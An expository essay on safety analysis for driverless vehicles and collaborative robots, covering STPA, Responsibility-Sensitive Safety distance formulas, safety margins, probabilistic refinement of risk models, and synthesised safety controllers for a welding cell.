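*The brake unit must measure the available braking force on every trip, and the driving computer must start braking early enough to stop with the force last measured. Until it has a measurement, it must assume 3 m/s².*

The team must also look at commands that are correct but badly executed, for example because a valve sticks.

STPA did not supply the number in the constraint. The analysis can show that a limit is needed, but somebody has to set its value by other means. In Leveson and Thomas's own aircraft example, the brakes must slow the plane within "TBD seconds" of landing at a rate of at least "TBD m/s²", where TBD means "to be determined".

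Finding the scenarios also depends on the analysts' imagination. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal procedure, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to let reviewers find gaps. A risk structure, by contrast, starts from hazards that somebody has already identified.

### What the comparisons found

Leveson claims that in every comparison with older methods, analysts using STPA found all the causes that the older methods found and many more, often involving software, at much lower cost. In some cases an accident had already happened without the analysts' knowledge, and only STPA found its cause. That is the right sort of test, but the handbook gives no figures and refers readers to workshop presentations.

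Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, ran what they believed to be the first controlled experiment on the question, comparing STPA with fault trees and with failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list how each part can fail and with what effect. Twenty-one students at the University of Stuttgart, randomly divided into three groups of seven, applied the methods to software controllers for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

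The students found significantly more distinct software safety requirements with STPA but needed more time. They rated the three methods about equally for ease of use, clarity and applicability. The result on time conflicts with Leveson's claim about cost, but both could be right, because the students were novices working from written instructions. Thomas (2024) says in *STPA Scenarios New Approach* that people need training and practice with a qualified instructor to become proficient.

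The experiment is weak evidence that STPA makes machines safer. The sample was small and included no practising safety analysts. The experiment measured how many different requirements the students found, so a trivial requirement counted as much as one that would prevent a fatal crash. This measure also favours STPA, because its steps turn each unsafe command directly into a requirement, while someone using a fault tree has to work out the requirements from combinations of causes.

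Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also describe an earlier case study by Leveson and colleagues, who compared STPA with ARP 4761, a recommended safety process for aircraft, by applying both to a wheel brake system. Leveson and colleagues reported that STPA identified hazards that ARP 4761 had missed, especially ones involving software, human factors and operations. This fits the argument about accidents without failed parts, but the study covered only one system, and Leveson invented STPA. A more convincing test would give experienced, independent teams the same system and the same number of hours, then count how many causes each team found of real accidents they hadn't been told about.

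### Deciding what to fix first

An STPA team can end up with a long list. Leveson and Thomas call STPA a "worst-case analysis method", and they tell analysts to keep an unsafe command on the list even if a backup exists, because the backup might not work. Suppose the team for the driverless vehicle has 300 constraints and can implement 100 of them before release. The list gives them no basis for choosing which 100. FMEA gives each failure a priority number, calculated from ratings of severity, frequency and the chance of detection, though such ratings have all the problems of a risk matrix.

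Leveson and Thomas reply that analysts can trace every result to the losses it could cause and rank the results accordingly. This helps with a satellite, where some results concern lost data and others lost lives, but hardly helps with a road vehicle, where nearly every result traces to death or injury. A guide by VTT, a Finnish research centre, covers this ranking as an extension to the four steps.

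A better reply is that the team should start before the design exists. Adding a measurement of braking force to a specification may cost almost nothing, whereas adding it to 10,000 finished vehicles requires a recall. If most constraints are cheap to add, the order in which the team adds them matters less. But vehicle makers reuse old components and change their software for years after release, so they still have to decide which constraints to add first.

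Ranking constraints mechanically by probability is dangerous because design errors have no failure records and would end up at the bottom. Defenders can also argue that any ranking by probability would therefore be worse than none, but the danger does not justify ignoring what the team knows. If one constraint concerns wet roads and another concerns a lightning strike during a software update, the team should deal with wet roads first because they are more likely, which is a judgement of probability, even if a rough one.

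### A fixed rule for following distance

Priorities matter less if one rule covers a large class of accidents. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed a set of such rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and automated driving technology. They thought it hopeless to prove safety by counting miles driven, partly because every change to the planning software would restart the count.

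They also accepted that no car can be absolutely safe, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop one of them from swerving into it. They want the automated car never to cause an accident and to be able to make up for reasonable mistakes by others. They took this aim from the legal duty of care and turned it into five rules: the car must not hit anyone from behind, must not cut in recklessly, must give way to a driver who fails to yield even when it has priority, must take care where visibility is poor, and must avoid an accident when it can do so without causing another.

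The rule about hitting someone from behind is the earlier worst-case rule for stopping distance, with one addition: the car behind may keep accelerating during its response time before it brakes. Let u be the speed of the car behind, v the speed of the car in front, ρ the response time and a the greatest acceleration during it. Let b be the minimum braking of the car behind and B the maximum braking of the car in front. The safe distance is

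d = uρ + ½aρ² + (u + aρ)²/(2b) − v²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative. The terms in uρ and aρ² are the distance that the car behind covers before it brakes. The next term is its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached by then, and the last is the braking distance of the car in front.

With both cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), a response time of 0.5 s, an acceleration of 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², this gives

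d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 m.

The car behind may come closer than the safe distance, for instance when the car in front slows down, but it must then respond within ρ and brake with at least b until the gap is safe again. Each dangerous period therefore begins at the safe distance, and the formula guarantees that the car can get through it without a collision. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms this part of RSS with a computer-checked proof.

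### Who chooses the braking values

The proof uses no probabilities, but the distance depends heavily on the values that go into it:

| Own minimum braking (m/s²) | Front car's maximum braking (m/s²) | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 22.0 m |
| 4 | 8 | 40.4 m |
| 4 | 9 | 43.2 m |
| 4 | no limit | 65.4 m |

Engineers have to decide whether to assume the vehicle can brake at 6 m/s² or only at 4, and assuming 4 nearly doubles the gap it must keep. If they assume 6 and the vehicle keeps a 22-metre gap, but weak brakes deliver only 4, then in the worst case it hits the stopped car at about 44 km/h.

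Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a very high value for the front car's braking makes the assumption safer but the driving extremely defensive. With no limit, the vehicle must treat every car ahead as if it were standing still. They want regulators to set the values, with different ones for wet or icy roads.

A regulator could set RSS's braking limit without any statistics. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the line that RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving as a social one, which depends on what a particular society accepts. Speed limits are partly conventions too, and people can follow a convention whether or not its origin was scientific. But a regulator who chose 8 m/s² without asking how often cars brake harder than that would not know how much protection the rule gave. Suppose that one emergency stop in 1,000 exceeds 8 m/s² and one in 100,000 exceeds 9.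 Raising the limit to 9 would then add 2.8 metres to the following distance and cover 99% of the stops that exceed 8. Without those frequencies, the regulator could not tell whether the extra distance was worth having. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) cites one work that already uses such data, calibrating the model on recordings of ordinary driving.

RSS also assumes that the vehicle knows where the other cars are, and its inventors use probabilities to address this assumption. They aim for at most one death in a billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate they give for human drivers, and argue that their way of combining sensors can meet this target with about 100,000 hours of recorded data. Gleirscher notes that they calculate the probability of a sensing mistake for a vehicle with three redundant sensor systems.

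As in the earlier example with three sensors, redundancy reduces the testing needed, provided the systems' errors are independent. If each of two systems makes a dangerous mistake less than once in about 32,000 hours, both make one in the same hour less than once in a billion hours. By the 3/t rule, showing that each system meets its rate takes about 95,000 hours without a mistake. So RSS plans without probabilities, given the braking values, but the safety argument for the whole vehicle still depends on a probabilistic claim about its sensors.

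### Margins, barriers and inherently safe design

Choosing 4 m/s² for a vehicle that can usually manage 6 is a safety margin, and engineers used margins long before anyone calculated the risk of a whole machine. Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, collected 24 principles from the literature and sorted them into four groups. The driverless vehicle could use all four:

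- Inherently safe design removes a danger instead of containing it. The vehicle could be too slow to kill anyone in a pedestrian street.
- Safety reserves add strength or distance beyond the calculated need, such as brakes with twice the required force.
- Safe fail means that a fault leaves the machine in a harmless state. The brakes could close when they lose power.
- Procedural safeguards are practices such as inspection and training.

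The philosophical defence of these principles uses a distinction from decision theory, where "risk" means that the probabilities are known and "uncertainty" means that they are not. Uncertainty also includes outcomes that nobody has thought of. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, lists five things that safety factors guard against: higher loads than expected, worse materials than expected, an imperfect theory of how the part fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Statistics can partly describe the variation in loads and materials. The other three are possible errors in the analysis, and Hansson finds it hard to see how a calculation could correct for the chance that it is wrong.

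Even for loads, ordinary test data can't establish the probabilities of the extreme values that matter most to engineers. Suppose the load on a brake part averages 1 unit with a standard deviation of 0.2. Two standard curves, the gamma and the lognormal, would fit ordinary test data about equally well, and both give a chance of about 15% that the load exceeds 1.2. For a load above 2, the gamma gives a chance of 1 in 29,000 and the lognormal 1 in 6,300. Above 3, they differ by a factor of more than 1,000. A part designed for a load of 3 has a large safety margin whichever curve is right.

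The case for several independent barriers is similar. Hansson imagines a ship that a probabilistic analysis has found practically unsinkable, so that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion per life saved. He argues that a good engineer would fit them anyway, because the analysis might be wrong and the result would be disastrous. The *Titanic*, whose builders relied on watertight compartments, carried lifeboats for only about half the people on board.

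A Bayesian would answer that this doubt is itself a probability. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) describes the Bayesian ideal as assigning a definite probability to every statement about the world, including the statement that the analysis is wrong. If the engineers allow a 1% chance that sinking is 1,000 times as likely as they calculated, the cost per life saved falls from $1,000 million to about $91 million. With a 10% chance, it falls to about $10 million. The decision may then depend on whether the figure is 1% or 10%, which no shipping record can settle. The doubt can enter the calculation, as the Bayesian says, but Hansson is right that including it does not make the answer well founded.

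### What a margin costs

Hansson's argument gives engineers a reason to put lifeboats on a ship, but not a way to work out how many are enough or a reason not to carry two sets. Beyond some point, the money or space that a margin takes up would save more lives elsewhere. Longer RSS distances, for example, reduce the number of cars a lane can carry. If every car is 5 metres long and drives at 20 m/s, a 22-metre gap lets about 2,700 cars an hour through, and a 40.4-metre gap about 1,600. Longer gaps might also tempt other drivers to cut in, which would create the danger that the margin was meant to prevent. Drivers can also offset a margin by taking more risks, and Hansson cites evidence that they drove faster or braked later in cars with better brakes.

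Traditional safety factors came with little explanation of their size. In the 1860s the German railway engineer August Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for parts under tension. Such a number can earn trust if the structures built with it stay up, but this is evidence from frequencies, even if nobody states it as a probability. Modern practice is more explicit about probability. TUM's *Structural design code of the 21th century* describes the method in the European building codes as "semi probabilistic". Engineers apply fixed factors to loads and materials, and the codes are meant to ensure that the resulting structures meet a stated level of reliability. The TUM project looks for reserves hidden in conservative simplifications, so that builders can balance safety against the use of material.

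Margins can also make a system seem safer than it is. Thorburn and MacArthur, writing about structural codes, held that adjusting safety factors mostly affects cost and serviceability, and that gross errors in design or construction are the greatest risk to the public. This seems especially relevant to software, because code can't be made more correct than necessary in the way a brake disc can be made stronger than necessary. A margin elsewhere in the system can still compensate for some software errors. For example, a longer following distance gives a slow program time to react, but no distance is enough if the program never detects the car in front.

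In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, Doorn and Hansson (2011) recommend using both. They consider probabilistic analysis particularly useful for setting priorities and judging the effect of safety measures, neither of which a long STPA list helps with. They reserve safety factors for dangers that have no meaningful probability. To set the following gap, engineers could use recorded emergency stops to choose the braking value for the car in front, then add some distance for errors that the recordings cannot reveal. They could not calculate how much to add, but they could publish the added distance and its effect on traffic, so that a regulator can see how much of the gap comes from data and how much from caution.

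## Turning a qualitative model into a probabilistic one

Engineers have often proved properties of a structural model before they add probabilities to it, for example that a certain crash is unreachable or that one risk state is better than another. Some of these results still hold whatever the probabilities are. Others hold only under extra conditions, and a few can reverse.

### Probabilities only on allowed steps

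A trace is a finite sequence of events that a model allows, such as a near-collision beginning, braking ending it, and the brakes then degrading. In their 2021 article, Gleirscher and colleagues define refinement by comparing traces. A model Q refines a model P if

traces(Q) ⊆ traces(P),

so Q can do only what P could already do. The definition doesn't require Q to do anything in particular. A vehicle that never leaves its depot has a single trace, the empty one, and therefore refines every model.

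Probabilistic refinement applies the same idea to a Markov chain. Let T be a structural model and M a chain with the same states. M refines T if

P(s, s′) > 0 only when T allows the step from s to s′.

The probabilities can otherwise take any values, as long as those of the steps leaving each state add up to 1. If M is more detailed than T, for instance because it also records the vehicle's speed, each detailed state must belong to one risk state. Every step with a positive probability must then either stay within a risk state or follow a step that T allows. McIver and Morgan's book *Abstraction, Refinement and Proof for Probabilistic Systems* (2005) develops a theory of this kind for programs. In this theory, a program that chooses between two outcomes at random refines one that leaves the choice open.

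If a state is unreachable in T, the probability of reaching it in M is zero. Suppose that no path in T leads from the start to a collision. Then any finite path in M from the start to a collision includes at least one step that is missing from T and so has probability zero. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the whole path also has probability zero. There are only countably many such paths, so their probabilities sum to zero, and the probability of reaching a collision in M is zero.

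The proof holds for every policy in a Markov decision process, even if the probability of a step depends on everything that happened before it. It uses no estimates, so a wrong failure rate or an overlooked correlation cannot undermine the result. The result fails only if the structural model excludes a step that the real machine can take.

The reverse does not follow. A collision can be reachable in T and still have probability zero in M if an engineer has entered 0 for one of the steps. This mistake is easy to make with test data. If 1,000 near-collisions have all ended safely, the observed frequency of collisions is 0, and a chain built from that frequency makes a collision impossible. Engineers can prevent this by also requiring a positive probability on every step that T allows.

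### Why recovery needs further assumptions

Refinement does not similarly preserve the claim that a machine eventually recovers from a hazard. For example, a model of a vehicle that does nothing after its brakes weaken refines the structural model, even though the vehicle never recovers.

Suppose that a vehicle with weak brakes is looking for a place to pull over, and in each minute it either finds one or doesn't. The structural model allows the search to fail for ever. If the chance of success in each minute is at least 0.2, whatever happened before, the chance that the vehicle is still searching after k minutes is at most

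0.8ᵏ,

which is 11% after ten minutes and 0.12% after thirty. The vehicle then finds a place with probability 1, by the same argument that earlier made a collision certain on an endless drive. As with the vehicle that keeps learning, the argument fails if the chance shrinks quickly enough, for instance as traffic builds up.

Other road users can also prevent recovery. If the model doesn't restrict their behaviour, it allows a car to fill the gap every time the vehicle tries to move over. The engineer has to assign a probability to being blocked or assume that other road users don't block the vehicle forever. If the vehicle can crash during the search, recovery is no longer certain. With a 0.2 chance of success and a 0.001 chance of a crash in each minute, the vehicle recovers with probability 0.2/0.201, or about 99.5%.

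Engineers can prove that recovery has probability 1 without choosing exact probabilities. In *Qualitative Probabilistic Modelling in Event-B* (2007), Hallerstede and Hoang extended Event-B, a method of developing systems by refinement, with a probabilistic choice that has no stated probabilities. The engineer defines a measure of how far the system is from its goal, and shows that the measure is bounded and that the choice always has some chance of reducing it. The proof doesn't limit how long recovery takes. A vehicle with a 0.2 chance of recovering in each minute and one with a 0.002 chance both recover with probability 1, but the first takes five minutes on average and the second takes more than eight hours.

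### Putting numbers on a cut set

Suppose a vehicle fails to detect a pedestrian only if both of its sensors fail, and each sensor has a 0.0001 probability of failing in a given hour. The minimal cut set is {a, b}, where a and b are the two sensor failures. To calculate the probability that both sensors fail, engineers also need to know how the failures are related, which the cut set doesn't show.

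If the failures are independent, the probability that both sensors fail in the same hour is

0.0001 × 0.0001 = 10⁻⁸,

or 1 in 100 million. Now suppose that 5% of each sensor's failures have a shared cause, such as a power surge, that disables both. The probability becomes

0.05 × 0.0001 + (0.95 × 0.0001)² ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁶,

or about 5 in a million, which is some 500 times higher. Almost all of it comes from the shared failures. If the engineers know nothing about how the failures are related, they can say only that the probability is at most 0.0001, because both sensors cannot fail more often than one of them does.

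Even if only one failure in 10,000 had a shared cause, shared failures would add another 1 in 100 million and double the result. To defend the figure of 1 in 100 million, the engineers would have to show that shared failures are rarer still, and no realistic test would produce enough sensor failures to show that. A third sensor of the same type would not help much. If failures were independent, it would reduce the probability to 1 in a trillion, but if the shared cause disables all three sensors, the probability stays at about 5 in a million.

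The engineers can add the shared cause to the fault tree as a basic event c that disables both sensors. The minimal cut sets are then {a, b} and {c}, the same pattern as the two brake circuits with one power supply. Most of the error in the calculation that assumed independence therefore came from the structure of the tree, and a more precise estimate of a or b would not have corrected it.

A complete fault tree gives an upper limit on the probability of the top event without assuming that events are independent. That probability is at most the sum of the probabilities of the minimal cut sets, and each cut set is at most as likely as its least likely event. Suppose each seal in the brake example has a 0.0001 probability of leaking in a given hour, and the power supply has a 0.000001 probability of failing. The probability of losing both circuits is then between 1 in a million, from the power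 supply alone, and 101 in a million. If all the events are independent, it is 1.01 in a million, and the power supply accounts for 99% of it. If 5% of the leaks are shared, leaks contribute five times as much as the power supply, so they should be addressed first.

The calculation also depends on how long a failure lasts. The figures above assume that the vehicle detects a failed sensor and that somebody replaces it within the hour. If failures go undetected, each sensor has about a 9.5% chance of having failed after 1,000 hours. The chance that both have failed by then is about 0.9%, even if they fail independently.

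### When a ranking of states survives

Gleirscher's partially comparable order ranks one risk state above another if its active hazards are a subset of the other's. It is natural to read this as a claim that the better state has less expected harm, but that requires a further condition. Let H(A) be the expected harm when exactly the hazards in the set A are active. The order agrees with expected harm if and only if

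H(A without f) ≤ H(A)

for every set A and every hazard f in it. In words, removing a hazard must never increase the expected harm, whichever other hazards are present. The condition is sufficient because engineers can get from any set to a smaller one by removing hazards one at a time. It is necessary because each single removal is one of the comparisons that the order makes. With six hazards there are 6 × 2⁵ = 192 removals to check.

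The condition holds if each hazard has its own independent chance of causing the same accident, since removing one can then only lower the total chance. It fails when one hazard offsets another. Suppose a team lists hard braking as a hazard because the vehicle behind may not stop in time. In the earlier illustration with light traffic behind, the probability that a near-collision led to a collision of some kind was 0.11 if the vehicle did not brake and 0.05 if it did. If all the collisions are equally harmful, removing "hard braking" from the state more than doubles the expected harm, even though the order ranks the new state as better.

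The team could fix this by listing only *needless* hard braking as a hazard. The problem can also arise with the robot gripper in Gleirscher's 2019 paper, because the high pressure that can crush a workpiece may also stop a slippery gripper from dropping it.

The formula for H also assumes that expected harm depends only on the active hazards. A vehicle parked with broken brakes has no active hazard, so the order ranks it above a vehicle driving with weak brakes. But the parked vehicle might well be in more danger if it is on the narrow shoulder of a fast road at night. The order also ranks the parked vehicle equal to one driving normally, although their expected harms are unlikely to be exactly the same. At best, then, only the strict preferences carry over to the probabilistic model.

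Rankings by worst case reverse more easily. A state that leads to harm of severity 9 with probability 0.001 ranks above one that leads to harm of severity 5 with probability 0.1, but its expected harm is 0.009, compared with 0.5 for the other. The ranking reverses whenever the milder harm is more likely by a factor greater than the ratio of the severities, which here is 9/5 = 1.8. In Gleirscher and colleagues' manual driving example, the worst cases of the states with active hazards range only from 17 to 20, so an 18% difference in likelihood could reverse any of those comparisons.

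Ranking two states by their worst cases gives the same order as ranking them by expected harm if the state with the worse worst case is also at least as likely as the other to exceed any given level of harm. Kaplan and Garrick's risk curves for the two states then do not cross. If the curves cross, the two rankings may differ, and engineers should not present a worst-case ranking as a ranking of expected harm.

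A controller that ranks states correctly by risk can still choose the wrong plan, because a plan's risk also depends on how long the vehicle spends in each state. Suppose that a vehicle with weak brakes crashes once in 10,000 hours of ordinary driving and once in 1,000 hours of crossing lanes to reach the shoulder. Crossing is the worse state, but it lasts a minute, whereas the drive to the workshop takes an hour. The crash probability is therefore about 1 in 60,000 for crossing and 1 in 10,000 for driving on. The vehicle should cross unless waiting on the shoulder is dangerous. A controller that only moved to better-ranked states would stay in its lane.

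### Intervals as a halfway step

Engineers can move from a diagram to exact probabilities in stages. Jonsson and Larsen's *Specification and Refinement of Probabilistic Processes* (1991) introduced models in which each step carries a set of permitted probabilities. A structural model is the vaguest case, since it permits any probability from 0 to 1 on an allowed step and only 0 on a forbidden one. A Markov chain is the most precise, with one probability for each step. Narrowing an interval is a refinement, because every chain that fits the narrower interval also fits the wider one. If engineers prove an upper limit on the collision rate for the wide intervals, that limit therefore still holds when new evidence narrows them.

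Rating categories can supply the starting intervals. *Supporting Risk Management for Medical Devices via the Riskman Ontology and Shapes* (2024), which proposes a standard vocabulary for the risk files of medical devices, gives a typical five-level scale. "Occasional" means a probability from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³, "probable" means 10⁻³ to 10⁻², and "improbable" means below 10⁻⁵. The paper's reason for using such a scale is that exact probabilities are almost impossible to obtain for hypothetical events.

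Suppose that a team uses these levels to rate a vehicle. Near-collisions are "occasional", at 0.0001 to 0.001 an hour, and a collision is a "probable" result of a near-collision, at 0.001 to 0.01. The collision rate then lies between

0.0001 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁷ and 0.001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵

an hour, or between one in 10 million hours and one in 100,000. If the target is at most one collision in a million hours, the model does not determine whether the vehicle meets it. If the team converted the result back into a category, it would be "improbable" throughout, and the team would not even see that the question was open.

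The intervals do show which estimates to narrow:

| Near-collisions per hour, at most | Collisions per near-collision, at most | Collisions per million hours, at most | Target of 1 met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 10 | undecided |
| 0.0003 | 0.01 | 3 | undecided |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 3 | undecided |
| 0.0003 | 0.003 | 0.9 | yes |

The team has to work on both estimates, because narrowing only one is not enough unless it falls to the bottom of its range. If the vehicle had another hazard that caused at most one collision in 100 million hours, the team would not need to refine its estimate, because that hazard would account for no more than 1% of the target.

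The rate of near-collisions is easier to narrow than the fraction that end in a collision. If the vehicle has ten near-collisions in 100,000 hours of driving, the team can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.0002 an hour. To show that at most 0.003 of near-collisions end in a collision, the team needs about 1,000 near-collisions without a collision. Even at 0.0003 near-collisions an hour, that would take more than 3 million hours of driving. By the 3/t rule, 3 million hours without a collision would demonstrate the target directly. Splitting the problem therefore saves road testing only if the team can stage near-collisions on a test track or in a simulator.

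The calculated limits hold even if the true values change from hour to hour or depend on each other, provided they stay within their ranges, but the answer gets less precise as the model gets more detailed. If a scenario has six successive steps and each step's probability is uncertain by a factor of ten, the scenario's probability is uncertain by a factor of a million.

### A safety controller for a welding cell

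In 2019 Gleirscher listed probabilistic semantics for risk factors, meaning a mathematical definition of factors with probabilities, as future work. In *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots*, Gleirscher and Calinescu (2020) used risk factors to generate a Markov decision process for a manufacturing cell at a British company. An operator and a robot arm exchanged workpieces at a shared bench, and the robot held each piece at a spot welder. A range finder and a light barrier triggered an emergency stop if anyone came too close. Gleirscher and Calinescu wanted a controller that could choose gentler responses, such as slowing the robot or limiting its force, and then resume work without causing an accident.

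They modelled seven critical events. Four are hazards:

- the operator and the robot use the bench at the same time
- the operator reaches into the bench area while the robot is away
- the operator is in the guarded area while the machines are active
- the operator is close to the active welder

The other three are accidents: a hard collision with the robot arm, a burn from welding sparks, and contact with the arm.

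For each hazard, the engineer specifies in Gleirscher's tool Yap when the hazard is present, which sensor detects it, which responses are available, and how likely and how severe an accident is if nothing responds in time. Yap translates this into commands with probabilities. For example, the range finder misses 5% of the people who enter the cell. When the operator comes close to the welder, the risk factor therefore becomes active with probability 0.95 and enters an extra phase for undetected hazards with probability 0.05.

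The model also gives the operator a 10% chance of entering the cell while knowing that the machines are active, and an undetected hazard a 20% chance of causing an accident. If these chances are independent, one such opportunity leads to an undetected hazard and then an accident with probability

0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.001.

Gleirscher and Calinescu had no data from the company and describe their probabilities as "best guesses".

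PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, then calculates probabilities over all the model's reachable states and searches for the best policy. Gleirscher (2020) explains in *YAP* that Yap generates only parts of the probabilistic model. The engineer writes the description of the work process in PRISM's language.

A qualitative ranking still restricts the search. Engineers rank the robot's activities and safety modes by hand, and Yap lets a response switch to another mode only if that mode is ranked no riskier than the current one. This excludes any plan that passes through a riskier mode to reach a safer one, such as a vehicle crossing lanes to reach the shoulder. The restriction probably matters little in a welding cell, where the robot can usually just stop, but it could matter a great deal in traffic.

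### Model sizes, checks and results

Gleirscher and Calinescu built seven models, adding one critical event each time. Three of them show the growth:

| Critical events | Constraints | Risk states | States of the decision process | Transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 322 | 1,031 |
| 4 | 7 | 16 | 7,675 | 33,322 |
| 7 | 15 | 122 | 21,670 | 102,263 |

The constraints removed most of the 2,187 possible combinations of seven factors with three phases each. Adding the seventh event made the decision process slightly smaller because it came with six new constraints. Each PRISM search took less than a minute on a laptop processor.

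Some of the properties to check were qualitative, such as whether each hazard can occur, whether the cell can get stuck before a production cycle ends, and whether the controller handles every hazard and lets work resume. Others were numerical, such as whether the probability of avoiding every accident exceeds a set value.

The printed formula for handling every hazard is too weak. It requires only that, at *some* moment on every path, the controller deals with the hazard if it is active. Every path meets this condition at its start, because no hazard is active then. A 2022 version of the work requires the condition to hold at *every* moment. It also requires recovery with a probability above a chosen level, rather than with certainty, which avoids the problem with endless failure.

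To measure safety, Gleirscher and Calinescu took every state in which the controller had sensed a critical event but no accident had happened. They calculated the probability of reaching a safe state before an accident. The results for the full model depended heavily on what PRISM was asked to optimise:

| Aim of the search | Worst state | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Use the controller as much as possible and finish the tasks | 0 | 0.94 |
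| Maximise productivity and finish the tasks | 0 | 0.72 |
| Make the best use of the controller, given its effort and nuisance | 1 | 1 |

The last policy is perfectly safe by this measure, but the measure covers only what happens after the controller has sensed the hazard. It leaves out accidents caused by the range finder missing someone, which may be the ones a company worries about most.

A deeper problem is that PRISM searched for one policy for the entire cell, so it chose some of the operator's actions as well as the controller's. If the operator can either leave the cell or step closer to the welder, a search for the safest policy can have the operator leave every time, and the controller gets credit for an accident that the operator avoided. Gleirscher and Calinescu acknowledge that a policy is safe only relative to such decisions, and that high accident freedom is limited evidence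 that the controller is effective. They suggest treating the controller and its surroundings as opponents in a game. That seems right, because safety engineers need the controller's best choice against the worst that other people might reasonably do.

The figures are also hard to reconcile. For the decision process as a whole, the formula takes the lowest probability over all policies, which is 0.93 for the worst state. No policy should therefore score below 0.93 from any of these states, yet two policies in the table score 0. The perfect score needs independent confirmation before anyone relies on it.

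### Later versions

In *Verified Synthesis of Optimal Safety Controllers for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022), Gleirscher, Calinescu and colleagues changed the model so that the controller and the rest of the cell take turns, which stops them from competing to act in the same state. The engineer can specify several responses to each hazard. If the operator is close to the welder, for example, the controller might stop everything, put the machines into a monitored idle state, or switch the robot to hand guidance. A second tool, EvoChecker, searches for controllers that balance productivity, nuisance to the operator and risk.

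In this version, the remaining choices of the operator and the machines are random, so PRISM can no longer pick helpful actions for the operator. But the result depends on the probabilities assigned to the operator's behaviour. A controller that performs well with an operator who behaves randomly may do badly with one who takes the same short cut every morning.

The researchers also translated the controller into executable code and tested it in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the cell. They reported high levels of freedom from accidents and a more useful process. They did not test the controller in the physical cell, partly because they had limited access to the laboratory's replica. In *Safety Controller Synthesis for a Mobile Manufacturing Cobot*, Stefanakos, Calinescu and Douthwaite (2022) describe a related case in which a mobile robot moves between several machines near an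 operator. They also tested their controller in a digital twin.

The translation into code can introduce errors. Gleirscher and Peleska (2021), in *Complete Test of Synthesised Safety Supervisors for Robots and Autonomous Systems*, argue that rigorous testing must accompany controller synthesis because the work involves several tools and levels of abstraction. They also state that the guarantee of acceptable risk holds only if the probabilistic assumptions err on the safe side.

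It is not always obvious which side that is. In the emergency braking illustration, braking cut the chance of a collision from 0.11 to 0.05 in light traffic but raised it to 0.17 with a lorry close behind. A controller designed on the seemingly cautious assumption that there is always a lorry would never brake. The calculated limit of 0.11 would be correct, but in light traffic the vehicle would have more than twice as many collisions as it would if it braked. A controller that cannot see behind the vehicle should brake if a lorry is there less than half the time. With an interval for the frequency of lorries, the engineers would see that the best action depends on it.

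### Generated models and the missing proof

The synthesis work shows that engineers can generate useful probabilistic models from risk factors, but not that the algebra of risk structures (the laws for combining and constraining them) still holds once the factors have probabilities. At least two of the laws need changes.

One is the law that combining a deterministic model with a copy of itself changes nothing. Suppose that two teams each include a factor for brakes that degrade on a given trip with probability 0.1. Composition keeps only the cases in which both copies agree. If the copies make separate random draws, both have degraded brakes with probability 0.01 and both have sound brakes with probability 0.81. Rescaling these so that they add up to 1 gives

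0.01 / (0.01 + 0.81) ≈ 0.012.

Merging the two teams' models reduces the probability of degraded brakes from 10% to 1.2%, although the brakes themselves have not changed. To prevent this, the definition of composition would have to ensure that the merged model draws each shared factor only once.

The law that constraints always refine a model can also fail once probabilities are added. Suppose that a near-collision has a 90% chance of ending through braking, a 5% chance of ending through swerving and a 5% chance of ending in a collision. A new constraint then rules out swerving. If the engineer rescales the remaining probabilities, the chance of a collision rises to 5/95, or about 5.3%. If every near-collision that needed a swerve now ends in a collision, it rises to 10%. The constrained model still has no new behaviour, and unreachable states keep probability zero, but an upper limit calculated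 earlier for collisions may no longer hold.

The law works better when a constraint removes one of the controller's options without changing the possible outcomes of the others. The controller then has fewer policies to choose from, so the highest risk any policy can cause cannot rise. The lowest achievable risk cannot fall, and it may rise if the constraint removes the safest option.

*Prüfbare Erreichung von prüfbar sichersten Zuständen autonomer Maschinen in seltenen Szenarien*, the German Research Foundation (DFG) summary of the project that developed risk structures, lists the theory and its basic algebraic properties among the results. It describes further work, including linking Yap to an automatic refinement checker and studying more mitigation orders, but does not mention a probabilistic version of the algebra.

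Engineers can use a generated model without such a proof, because PRISM checks each model directly. But they cannot use results about the parts to infer that a combined model is safe, so they have to generate and check the whole model again whenever they add a hazard. In the welding cell, for example, when PRISM maximised productivity, the average probabilities of avoiding an accident for the seven models were 1, 0.88, 0.80, 1, 0.71, 1 and 0.72. Adding the fifth critical event, the operator reaching into the bench area, reduced the average from 1 to 0.71, the lowest of the seven.
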